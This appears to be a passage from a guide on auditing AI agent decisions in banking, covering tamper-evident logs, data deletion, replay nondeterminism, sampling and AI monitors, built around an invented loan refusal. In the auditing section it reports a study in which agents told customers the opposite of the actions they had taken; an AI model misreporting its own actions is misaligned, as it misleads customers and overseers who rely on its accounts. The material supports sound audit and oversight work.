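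For a bank, depositing the latest hash with its external auditor every hour would probably be enough. The deposits would take up about 280 kB a year (24 × 365 × 32 bytes). The bank could still rewrite a record made at 10:42 until the next deposit at 11:00, but any later change would leave a mismatch. It could also print the latest hash on each refusal letter, which would give copies to people who have a reason to check.

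Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will examine a particular hash. Spot checks work well against repeated tampering but poorly against a single change. If an auditor checks a random 10% of deposits, a change that affects only one deposit has a 90% chance of going undetected. The chance that thirty such changes would all go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

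### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that a particular calculator call is in the log that a deposited hash covers, an auditor has to work through every later entry up to that hash. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this would take about 800 MB of data for a random entry in an 80-million-entry log. Their design reduced that to about 3 kB.

It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With the refusal letter as a fourth record, the loan's tree would look like this:

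```
a = H(search)   b = H(calculator call)   c = H(review)   d = H(letter)
e = H(a, b)                              f = H(c, d)
root = H(e, f)
```

The bank deposits only the root. To prove that the calculator call is in the log, the bank gives the auditor the record of the call and the two hashes a and f. The auditor calculates b from the record, e from a and b, and the root from e and f, then compares this root with the deposited one. The auditor doesn't need to see any other record, which is useful when the others belong to different applicants.

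Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a full tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Proofs can be longer when the tree is only partly full, but Crosby and Wallach show that they never need more than twice as many hashes as the tree has levels, which is 40 here.

A proof of this kind shows that a record is in today's log, but not that today's log continues yesterday's. The owner might have gone back to an earlier point and rewritten the log from there. Merkle trees were already well known in 2009, and Crosby and Wallach's main addition was a second proof for this case. The owner supplies just enough hashes for the auditor to recalculate the old and new roots, which is possible only if the new log begins with an exact copy of the old one.

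Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including signatures. If a bank made 10,000 decisions a day with ten records each, the prototype could process the day's 100,000 records in about a minute. The method has also long been used on the public internet. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?* that the same kind of tree is used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

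### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale to rate how well a record is protected. The last column below adds what someone with full control of the log store could still do.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nobody can verify the entries | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The store prevents deletion and reordering | Get round the store's own controls and alter an entry |
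| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the later links | Rebuild the whole chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check who signed the entries | Rebuild and sign again, if they also hold the key |

The scale doesn't cover whether records are deposited with an outside party, so it is a poor guide to how well a log is protected from its owner. A level 2 chain would expose a rewrite by the bank if its latest hash went to an auditor every hour, but a level 3 log that never leaves the bank might not. It is still useful to ask a supplier first what level its system reaches, because many agent systems would score zero. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their own gateway, Aegis, signs and chains its records with a short delay to each call, which shows that level 3 is practical.

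### Finding records that nobody wrote

These methods protect a record only after it enters the log. The assistant's €2,400 would pass every check because nobody changed it after it was entered. If the software never recorded the calculator call, the chain would link the search directly to the review and show no error.

Sequence numbers expose some of these gaps. The component that does the work should number its own records, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that one went missing on the way to the log. If the log store assigns the numbers instead, it will number only the records that arrive, and a lost record will leave no gap. Some gaps don't indicate a lost record, since many databases use up a number when an operation fails, so the bank should record failures too.

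Records missing from the end of the sequence leave no gap in the numbering. If the last ten records of the day disappear, the numbers stop earlier. Depositing the latest number along with the latest hash makes such losses detectable for records up to the deposit. Sequence numbers also can't reveal missing records from a component that never issued a number, such as a new calculator that nobody connected to the log.

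For that, the bank has to compare its log with systems that count the same events for other reasons. Besides matching logged letters with those the letter system sent, it could compare:

- applications received with runs started;
- model requests in the log with those on the supplier's invoice;
- refusals in the log with refusals in the loan accounts.

The invoice is especially useful because the supplier has its own reason to count every request. These comparisons can show that a record is missing, but they can't restore its contents. They work best when run daily, while the engineers can still use the short-lived traces to find out what failed.

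### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK's Post Office scandal shows the danger of courts trusting computer records that the accused cannot test. From 1999 the Post Office required subpostmasters, who run local branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

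In the December 2019 *Horizon Issues* judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. Until 2015, Fujitsu's logs of privileged access showed when staff logged on and off but not what they did in between, so nobody could use them to rule out interference with a particular branch's accounts.

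The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. An Act passed in May 2024 quashed convictions dating from 1999 onwards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In July 2025, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams concluded in the first volume of its report that some Post Office employees knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate.

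Fujitsu's standard witness statements described how it protected its archive using checksums, which serve a similar purpose to hashes, and a check for gaps in the message numbers. These could show that a transaction hadn't changed since it entered the archive, but not that it was correct when it arrived or that the subpostmaster had entered it. Even a perfect hash chain would have the same limits, so a bank also needs to record every change that administrators make to live data, in a log that those administrators can't edit.

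The courts made the records harder to challenge because, in England and Wales, they presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. The Post Office was among the bodies that wanted the section repealed, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*.

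The other side usually holds the evidence the defence needs to rebut a presumption. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, told the ministry that Horizon defendants had struggled to get system logs and error reports. In a 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

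The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026, peers proposed reinstating section 69, and in March they proposed a milder version requiring a court to be reasonably satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. They withdrew both proposals. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the March amendment, had the impression that the minister would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The published text of UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) is dated 8 May. The presumption survived the bill, but anyone relying on it should check whether the rules have since changed.

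The main argument for caution is that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down. The ministry gave this warning, according to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Lord Arbuthnot replied that other countries manage, citing the minister's own letter to him, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The ministry has also suggested separating evidence that a device only records, such as a photograph or message, from evidence that software generates, including AI. That would narrow the burden a good deal. In the loan case, the stored payslip and the reviewer's click would be recorded evidence, while the 45% ratio and the recommendation would be generated.

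Section 69 would have helped the loan applicant little, even if it had applied to civil disputes. The bank could truthfully have certified that its computers were working properly, since the search, the calculator and the log all did what their developers intended. The applicant needs to see the inputs, the policy version and the kind of known-fault lists that Horizon defendants struggled to obtain.

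### Keeping less personal data

The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its erasure. The bank can refuse an applicant's request to erase records that the law obliges it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. Once those grounds end, possible use in an audit is a weak reason to keep a named person's bank statements.

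Prompts make the problem worse because they combine material from many sources. Suppose the applicant's file includes three months of bank statements that show payments to a cancer clinic. If the software puts the whole file in the prompt, the log will contain health data that wasn't needed to calculate a debt ratio and that the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. Copies may also end up in the engineers' traces, the saved image of the reviewer's screen and the model supplier's logs.

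Leaving such data out of the prompt protects it best, and an auditor loses nothing. A separate program could extract the income and debts from the statements and pass only those to the assistant, with a reference to the line each figure came from. The statements would stay in the loan file, where the bank keeps them anyway. Some data will still reach the prompt, and the bank can protect it in three ways.

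| Method | What the bank does | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Removes or masks details before writing the log | The exact text that the model received |
| Separate encrypted store | Keeps content apart from the trace, with a reference and a hash | Nothing, if the references and keys survive |
| Key deletion | Destroys the key to one case's content | All content of that case, but not the proof that records existed |

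**Redaction** suits details that no audit question requires, such as account numbers. It is risky for anything else because nobody can undo it. A tool that masks every sum of money would remove the €2,400, and with it the evidence of the mistake. Redaction also prevents an exact replay, since the assistant might answer differently without the masked words. And it tends to miss details in free text. For example, a program that looks for diagnoses may not recognise "I fell behind while I was having treatment".

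This arrangement adds encryption to the separate storage that OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data. But the evidence now depends on two systems and a set of keys, and losing any one of them can make a case unreadable. The bank should regularly check that it can still open a sample of old cases.

**Key deletion.** If each case has its own encryption key, the bank can make the case's content unreadable by destroying the key, even in backups that would be hard to edit. At 10,000 decisions a day and 32 bytes per key, a year's keys take up about 117 MB. A single shared key wouldn't work, because destroying it would erase every case. The keys also need backups, and the bank has to delete those copies too. The GDPR doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so the bank should settle this with its data protection authority beforehand.

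### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Deletion and hash chains can coexist if the chain contains hashes of the encrypted content instead of the content. After the bank destroys the key, an auditor can still check that every link is intact and see that the case had, say, 14 records on 14 September, but can't read them. Crosby and Wallach's design can already keep the events in a separate store and only their locations in the tree.

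Hashing the readable text directly would be a mistake. If a record contained only a monthly income in whole euros, up to €10,000, anyone holding its hash could try all of the roughly 10,000 possible values in a fraction of a second and recover the income even after the bank had erased the text. If the bank needs a hash of readable text, it can add a long random value to the text before hashing and destroy that value when it erases the text.

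An auditor may also want proof that the bank deleted only the records it was supposed to. Crosby and Wallach call this "safe deletion". Each entry carries a label, and each point in the tree combines the labels below it. If the label were the date until which the bank must keep the record, each point would show the latest date beneath it. The bank could then remove a whole branch whose latest date had passed, keep the branch's hash and date, and show the auditor that it no longer had to keep anything under it. The bank has to choose the labels when it sets up the log, because their method doesn't allow new ones later.

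Erasure can also distort later audits of many decisions. If refused applicants request erasure more often than successful ones, the surviving records will overstate the bank's approval rate. Before deleting a case, the bank could add its outcome, policy version and month to a set of running totals. This protects privacy only when the groups are large, since a total of one refusal in a village may identify the applicant.

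### Who can read the records

No one person should be able to run the assistant, edit its log and sign the result. The bank can give engineers the traces without content, let auditors open the content of a named case for a stated reason, and leave the signing key with a third team. It could require two people to decrypt content in bulk. The bank should also log each time someone reads a record, because an employee who looks up a neighbour's loan file does harm without changing the file.

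The applicant may be entitled to see the read log. In June 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Pankki S* (C-579/21) that a bank customer was entitled to know when and why employees had looked at his data, but not normally to know their names. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the court would have to weigh the employees' rights too. The judgment concerned staff consulting a file, so it doesn't settle whether a refused applicant can learn who confirmed the refusal.

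The bank normally has one month to answer an access request. It can meet that deadline if every store has an index by case number, but searching the engineers' traces by hand would take much too long.

### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends normal deletion because somebody expects a dispute. If the loan applicant complains after 14 months, the hold has to cover more than the trace. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would also need:

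- the encrypted content and its key;
- versions 14 and 15 of the policy, and the dated list of index changes;
- the tool's definition and release number;
- the layout of the reviewer's screen and the caseload for that day;
- any copies that suppliers hold.

The key is easy to forget, because the system that deletes keys may be separate from the one that deletes files. If the hold protects only the files, the bank will preserve files it can't read. A keep-until date in the tree doesn't help, because nobody can change it after the deposit without breaking the hashes. The deletion software therefore has to check a separate list of holds each time it runs.

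A hold should name the case and the shared documents it depends on, because freezing the whole log over one complaint would keep thousands of other people's data without a good reason. If the bank no longer needs an applicant's data but the applicant needs it for a legal claim, the GDPR lets the applicant demand that the bank keep it and stop using it for most other purposes.

### When a supplier's contract ends

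If a supplier hosts the assistant, the bank may never have held some of the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues assume that no single organisation controls a language model's whole lifecycle, so they want audit trails to remain traceable across organisations even with partial information. Such tracing is possible only while each organisation keeps its own part of the records.

Data protection law can make the loss worse. When a supplier stops processing personal data for the bank, the GDPR requires it to delete or return the data, whichever the bank chooses. A manager who chooses deletion because it sounds safer could destroy the only record of what the assistant read before it refused the loan. The bank should ask for the data back first, check what it receives, and only then ask for deletion.

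The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires EU banks' contracts with technology suppliers to provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends or the supplier fails. This may not cover records the supplier regards as its own, such as its log of model updates, so the contract should name those records.

The export also has to be usable without the supplier's software. It needs the content, hashes, signatures and timestamps, the public keys for checking the signatures, and an explanation of each field. If the bank regularly received the supplier's latest hash during the contract, it can recalculate that hash from the export to check whether anything is missing or altered. The best test is to ask an auditor with no access to the supplier's system to reconstruct the decisions in a few old cases from the exported files.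 The bank should do this several months before the contract ends, while the supplier still has a commercial reason to fix any gaps.

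## Auditing one decision and many

When the refused applicant complains, the bank has intact records of the search, the calculator call and the review, but an auditor still has to turn them into a finding. The same records let the auditor check thousands of refusals that nobody has contested.

### A procedure for one decision

Nian and colleagues list the conditions for a defensible verdict but don't set out a procedure for reaching one. A procedure that works for the loan has seven steps:

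1. Fix the question. Records can't answer "Was the refusal fair?", but they can answer "Did the bank apply the policy in force to the applicant's verified income, and did a person approve the refusal before it went out?"
2. Collect the trace and everything it refers to, including the policy versions, the payslip, the reviewer's screen and the letter.
3. Verify integrity. The auditor recalculates the hashes, compares them with a deposited copy and looks for gaps in the numbering. This comes before any interpretation, because an altered record would mislead every later step.
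4. Build one timeline from all the systems, after checking their clocks. If the letter system's clock runs two minutes slow, a letter sent one minute after approval will seem to have gone out before it.
5. Compare each step with the rule in force at that moment, which may differ from today's.
6. Follow each fault back to the person or team who could have prevented it.
7. Return "complied", "violated" or "cannot be decided" for each rule. If a necessary field is missing, name it.

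In step 5, the auditor should judge the assistant by the calls it executed, not by its messages. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents against banking conduct rules and found 287 episodes with a violation. In 26.1% of them, two AI judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had taken. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal outside the permitted period and then told the customer that the period had expired.

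The auditor's file should also separate records from inferences, as Kim and colleagues do in LEDGER. For example, "Confirmed at 13:48:01" is a record, while "The reviewer did not check the income" is an inference, even if the evidence for it is strong.

### The loan case resolved

The timeline combines five sources. As before, the details are invented.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
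| 28 August | The bank builds the search index | Index history |
| 1 September | Version 15 comes into force, with a 43% limit | Policy store |
| 14 September, 10:42:07 | The assistant searches and receives version 14, with a 40% limit | Assistant's trace |
| 10:42:11 | The calculator receives €2,400 and returns 45% | Assistant's trace |
| 13:47:20 | The reviewer opens the case | Review software |
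| 13:48:01 | The reviewer confirms the refusal | Review software |
| 13:52:30 | The refusal letter goes out | Letter system |

The auditor can now decide all five of the bank's rules.

| Rule | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each refusal before the bank sends it | Complied | Approval came four and a half minutes before the letter |
| The assistant must use the policy version in force | Violated | Version 14 ended on 31 August |
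| The calculator must receive the verified income | Violated | It received €2,400, and the payslip shows €2,600 |
| The assistant must search the policy store in every case | Complied | The trace contains the search |
| Each refusal must state a reason | Complied | "Debt ratio too high" |

The last verdict shows how little a rule may require, since the bank complied by stating a reason that was wrong.

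The outcome may be correct despite the two violations, so the auditor recalculates the decision with each violation corrected separately and then with both corrected.

| Income used | Debt ratio | Version 14, limit 40% | Version 15, limit 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,400 | 1,080/2,400 = 45.0% | Refuse (as recorded) | Refuse |
| €2,600 | 1,080/2,600 = 41.5% | Refuse | Within the limit |

An auditor with only the retrieval record would find the outdated policy, compare the recorded 45.0% with the correct 43% limit, and conclude that the mistake had not changed the outcome. An auditor with only the tool-call record would correct the income, compare 41.5% with the 40% limit the assistant had applied, and reach the same conclusion about that mistake. Both conclusions would be reasonable, but together they would leave a wrongful refusal in place. An auditor who finds several faults therefore has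 to test them in combination. Two faults give four combinations and five give 32, which is still easy to test for a calculation like this one.

The audit found that the bank had no valid ground to refuse the loan on the debt ratio. The applicant may still not be entitled to the loan, because the bank may have other conditions. The bank should withdraw the refusal and decide again with the right policy and income.

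### Who was responsible

The policy mistake began when the bank built an index without version 15, four days before that version came into force, and then didn't rebuild the index. The record of approvals should show who released version 15 and whether anyone was responsible for updating the index. If no one was, the fault lies with whoever designed the release process.

The proposed and executed arguments both contain €2,400, so the income mistake came from the model. Because a model can't be held accountable for a mistake, the auditor has to find out who approved a calculator that accepts an income entered by a model.

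The hand-off record lets the auditor see that the reviewer opened neither the payslip nor the policy, and weigh that against the hidden figures and the day's caseload. If the auditor had only the reviewer's name and a click, the reviewer would look like the person who let both mistakes through. Someone judging the case could fairly conclude that it received no genuine consideration. The reviewer is partly responsible for that, but less so than whoever set the caseload and approved the screen.

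### Why a replay may give a different answer

The bank might try to check the finding by replaying the run. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the post's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

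Rounding alone would give the same error every time, but servers process several customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers, which changes the rounding error. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs too. The wording of a loan recommendation can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

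Reusing stored calculations can also change a model's output. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse the calculations for that text to save time. This happens constantly with agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, to rule out batching, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. With reuse off, all ten setups repeated every token exactly. With reuse on, the small model Qwen2.5-7B differed from the fully recalculated result in 37.4% of multi-step episodes. The share rose to 82.5% when the model's numbers were compressed from 16 bits to four.

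The contents of this cache are not part of the request, so a bank could store every word of a prompt and still lack something that affected the answer. When the researchers restored the cache to its earlier state, the results repeated exactly. Restoring it takes care, though. One server's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache in place. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

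The supplier may also have retired the model, and the bank will probably have rebuilt its index. If the auditor simply resubmitted the loan application, the assistant might now retrieve version 15, and the replay would hide the fault the auditor was investigating.

| What may have changed | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Temperature zero, or a fixed seed |
| Batch size | Serving software whose results don't depend on the batch |
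| Cached calculations | Switch reuse off, or restore the cache |
| Model | Keep the exact version |
| Index, policies and tools | Supply the recorded passages and results instead of searching again |

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) also separates the first two rows, because a seed controls random sampling but does not remove numerical differences.

### When replay is worth having

Exact repetition is available but can slow a server considerably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that provides it in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown from this approach on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower calculations, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why the technique is still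 used mostly for debugging and verification.

Newer methods aim to reduce this overhead. In *CoRun* (2026), 32 prompts gave identical results on each of three models whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32. But each output was at most eight tokens long, much shorter than a loan recommendation.

A bank can't avoid this drawback by using the repeatable mode only for audits. The server would then give the same answer in every audit run, but it would reliably reproduce the original answer only if the original run had used the same mode.

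The bank doesn't need a replay to audit the loan, because the stored inputs and outputs show which policy the assistant received and which income it entered, and anyone can repeat the division. Stored records are enough to establish what happened and whether it broke a rule. They are also better evidence than a replay, which can't show whether somebody altered the log. The replayed answer may differ even if the log is genuine, and may match a forged log if the forger replaced the prompt and answer together.

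Replay helps answer questions about what would have happened, such as whether the assistant would have recommended approval with version 15 and €2,600, or whether its repaired version handles the other affected applicants correctly. The auditor should run each version of the prompt many times and compare the results. A repeatable server removes random variation, so any difference must come from the changed input, but it also hides how close the decision was. The bank ought to know if an applicant's result depended partly on luck, as it did if the assistant refuses the same application in six of ten ordinary runs.

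### Choosing which decisions to examine

The loan procedure takes hours, so nobody can apply it by hand to every decision. A random sample gives an estimate for all of them. Suppose an auditor examines 300 random decisions and finds no fault. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of 300 sound cases in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the sample size, gives nearly the same answer. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean cases.

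Even if an auditor finds no faults in a sample of 300 decisions, a bank that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still be making almost 100 faulty ones daily. This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from about 1% to about 1.7%.

The auditor should draw the sample from the loan accounts rather than the trace store, which would leave out decisions that have no trace. Those decisions are among the most worrying, and a missing trace counts as a finding too.

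Risk-based samples focus on decisions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Good candidates include refusals just after a policy change, runs with blocked or repeated tool calls, and reviews shorter than a proper check requires. An auditor finds more faults per hour this way but can't use the sample to estimate the overall fault rate, so the two samples need separate reports.

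An error in the records can cause an auditor to select the wrong cases. An auditor looking for people harmed by the old limit might select refusals with a recorded ratio between 40% and 43%, since only those should change under version 15. That filter would miss the applicant, whose recorded ratio was 45%. The auditor has to recalculate the ratio from the verified income before selecting cases.

### Checking every trace automatically

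For some rules, a program can check every run instead of a sample. It can compare the policy version used with the version in force that day, or the calculator's input with the verified income. At 10,000 decisions a day, the two weeks from 1 to 14 September contain 140,000 runs, and a simple query would list every one that used version 14. After finding the error through one complaint, the bank could recalculate each refusal on that list and contact everyone whose corrected ratio was 43% or less.

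Rules written after the event are harder to check, particularly if they concern free text. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn each stored run into a short factual account, or ledger, without seeing any rules. A second model later checks new rules against the ledger alone. On 900 runs from three collections, a small model did at least as well with detailed prose ledgers as with the full runs on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. Checking eight rules on one long run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the ledger, instead of 240,000.

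The ledgers did worst on long tool outputs and on rules about what messages said. Fixed extraction software did better than the ledgers on some simple rules about a single action. A bank could use ledgers to find cases, but it would still need the original traces to decide them.

AI judges that apply rules directly can miss real violations or flag things that aren't violations. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 77% of 207 instances as violations, while people flagged 20%. The judge caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its warnings were right. For one rule that the researchers classed as critical, all of its warnings were wrong.

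Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found the opposite in a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations. In a batch of 100, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had often detected problems. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 later conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. Auditors should therefore test both whether an alert appears and what happens after it.

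If an auditor knows how often a checker catches faults and how often it raises false alarms, a standard correction gives the real fault rate:

real rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a checker flags 1.6% of decisions, catches 30% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions. The corrected estimate of the fault rate is (1.6 − 1)/(30 − 1), or about 2.1%, so the raw figure of 1.6% was too low. Zhang and colleagues note that this correction does not work when a checker flags nothing, as the gate on the coffee orders did.

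False alarms outnumber correct alerts when failures are rare. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. When 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its alerts were correct, and when 1% failed, only 6% were. With 10,000 runs a day and a 1% failure rate, the monitor would raise about 1,050 alerts a day, of which roughly 63 would be correct. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first. They also recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail, because an organisation could otherwise use the monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

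### Comparing groups

Some faults, such as a model refusing one group slightly more often, do not show up in any single trace, so an auditor has to compare rates across many traces.

If the bank refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 250 of 1,000 in another, the difference is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 8.7. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups may differ in debts or income. The auditor should compare applicants with similar verified finances before concluding that the system treats the groups differently.

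Traces are most useful for finding where a difference between groups begins. If the assistant often enters income after pension contributions, it will understate the income of employees with workplace pensions and leave most self-employed applicants unaffected. Comparing calculator inputs with verified incomes would reveal this error, whereas the final refusal rates would show only that employees did worse. Similarly, if the assistant recommends refusal equally often for two groups but reviewers overturn more refusals in one, the difference begins at the review.

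These comparisons need data about group membership, which a bank may not hold or may not be allowed to use. The bank should settle the legal basis for using the data before the audit and give the auditor the group labels separately from names.

### How well AI finds the faulty step

After a check flags a run, somebody has to find the step that went wrong. Two collections of annotated traces from 2025 became the usual tests for AI that does this. Who&When, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tests whether AI can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people marked the location and type of 841 errors. Early results were poor, but the best methods have improved a great deal since.

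| Test | Best early result | Best 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When, exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL research tasks, right place and type | 18.3% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL coding tasks, right place and type | 5.0% | 63.8% |

The 2026 results on Who&When come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method maps which steps used the output of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent misread it, and a later step reported the wrong count. The method correctly identified the misreading as the source of the error. Better models account for part of the progress, since one of the original 2025 methods reaches 31.5% to 37.5% accuracy at finding the exact step when run with current models.

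On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, the same method found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text traces and the responsible agent in 85.4% of the 89 traces to which that question applied. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers created these failures by inserting one controlled error into each successful run, and real failures are often less tidy.

The TRAIL results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools. Their software judges each span separately and also looks for patterns across the whole run. The same model, GPT-5.4, scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when it read whole traces in one go, so most of the improvement came from dividing up the work. The paper defines the score as the share of reported errors that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many errors the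 software missed.

High scores can also come from the way people labelled the traces. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of failed customer-service runs. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and people labelled that point as the error by convention. On Who&When, such rules are right only 12% to 16% of the time, so the newer results there reflect real skill.

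Deng and colleagues look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition works poorly in the loan case, where correcting either the policy search or the income alone still leaves a refusal. The review is the only single step that could have changed the outcome. A tool that followed the definition would identify the review as the decisive error or, if the trace stopped at the recommendation, find no decisive error. An auditor should have such tools list every fault they can find, as TRAIL does, and work out the combined effect separately.

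### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what an auditor can recover from it using implicit execution tracing, which hides signals in agents' wording. Each agent has its own secret key. An auditor with a register of the keys scores short stretches of text against each one and marks where the best-matching agent changes.

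The researchers removed all agent identifiers from the Who&When transcripts and asked three existing methods to name the agent responsible for each failure.

| | Complete transcripts | Identifiers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracing signals | 35.2–54.3% | 0–4.2% |
| With tracing signals | 33.1–54.2% | 21.5–24.5% |

The signals had little downside when the transcripts were complete. But with the identifiers removed, an auditor would still be wrong about three times out of four. That accuracy is enough to decide where to look first, but not to assign blame. Heavy rewriting weakens the signals. The method also requires control over how the model selects words, which a customer of a hosted model may not have.

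Other files would be more useful for the loan. If the bank had lost the whole trace, the auditor could still take the €1,080 of debt payments and the payslip from the loan file, look up version 15, and calculate a debt ratio of 41.5%, which is below the 43% limit. That would show that a refusal for "debt ratio too high" was wrong. The auditor couldn't tell whether the policy, the income or both had caused the error, or find the other applicants affected. The verdict would be "violated" for the outcome and "cannot be decided" for the steps.

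### Who should audit, and with what access

The team that built the assistant knows the records best and has the most to lose from a bad finding. It can run daily checks, but someone outside the team should investigate complaints and draw the samples. In a large bank, this could be the internal audit department, provided it doesn't report to the executive responsible for lending. An external auditor is preferable when the bank's management may be at fault, or when the bank wants to use the result to persuade outsiders.

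Independent auditors can do little without access, which should match their task. Nian and colleagues cite research by Abeba Birhane and others on barriers that deny auditors the access and resources they need.

| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| One contested decision | All records of the case, the keys to read them, and the policy and index history |
| Random sample | A complete list of decisions, and the right to choose from it |
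| Rule checks on all runs | The relevant fields from every trace, usually without names or free text |
| Replay | Recorded prompts, the same model version, and a test system that can't send real letters |
| Responsibility | Approvals, caseloads and interviews with staff |

The auditor's right to choose cases matters most, and it is the right a bank is most likely to resist. A bank that picks 300 cases for its auditor can get a perfect result whatever its actual fault rate. The auditor should choose the cases after the bank has deposited the hashes for the period, so that nobody can alter the selected records unnoticed. The auditor needs the same access to suppliers' records, which a bank can usually secure only in the original contract.

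### Timing a reconstruction

A drill shows whether the procedure works before a real complaint depends on it. Someone picks an old decision at random, and people who didn't build the system try to reach a verdict on every rule while a colleague records how long they take. A useful set of drills would include a decision near the end of its retention period, one that needs a supplier's records, and one with a fault known only to the organiser.

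The result should separate working time from waiting time. A team might spend six hours on a case over 11 days because the supplier took nine days to confirm the model version. A clause in the contract might shorten that wait, but more staff wouldn't. The team should also count the rules it couldn't decide and list the fields it lacked, since each missing field is something specific for the engineers to fix.

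A drill can also measure how long it takes to verify the records' integrity. The drill covers only part of the delay between a violation and its discovery, and most of that delay may pass before anyone looks at the case.

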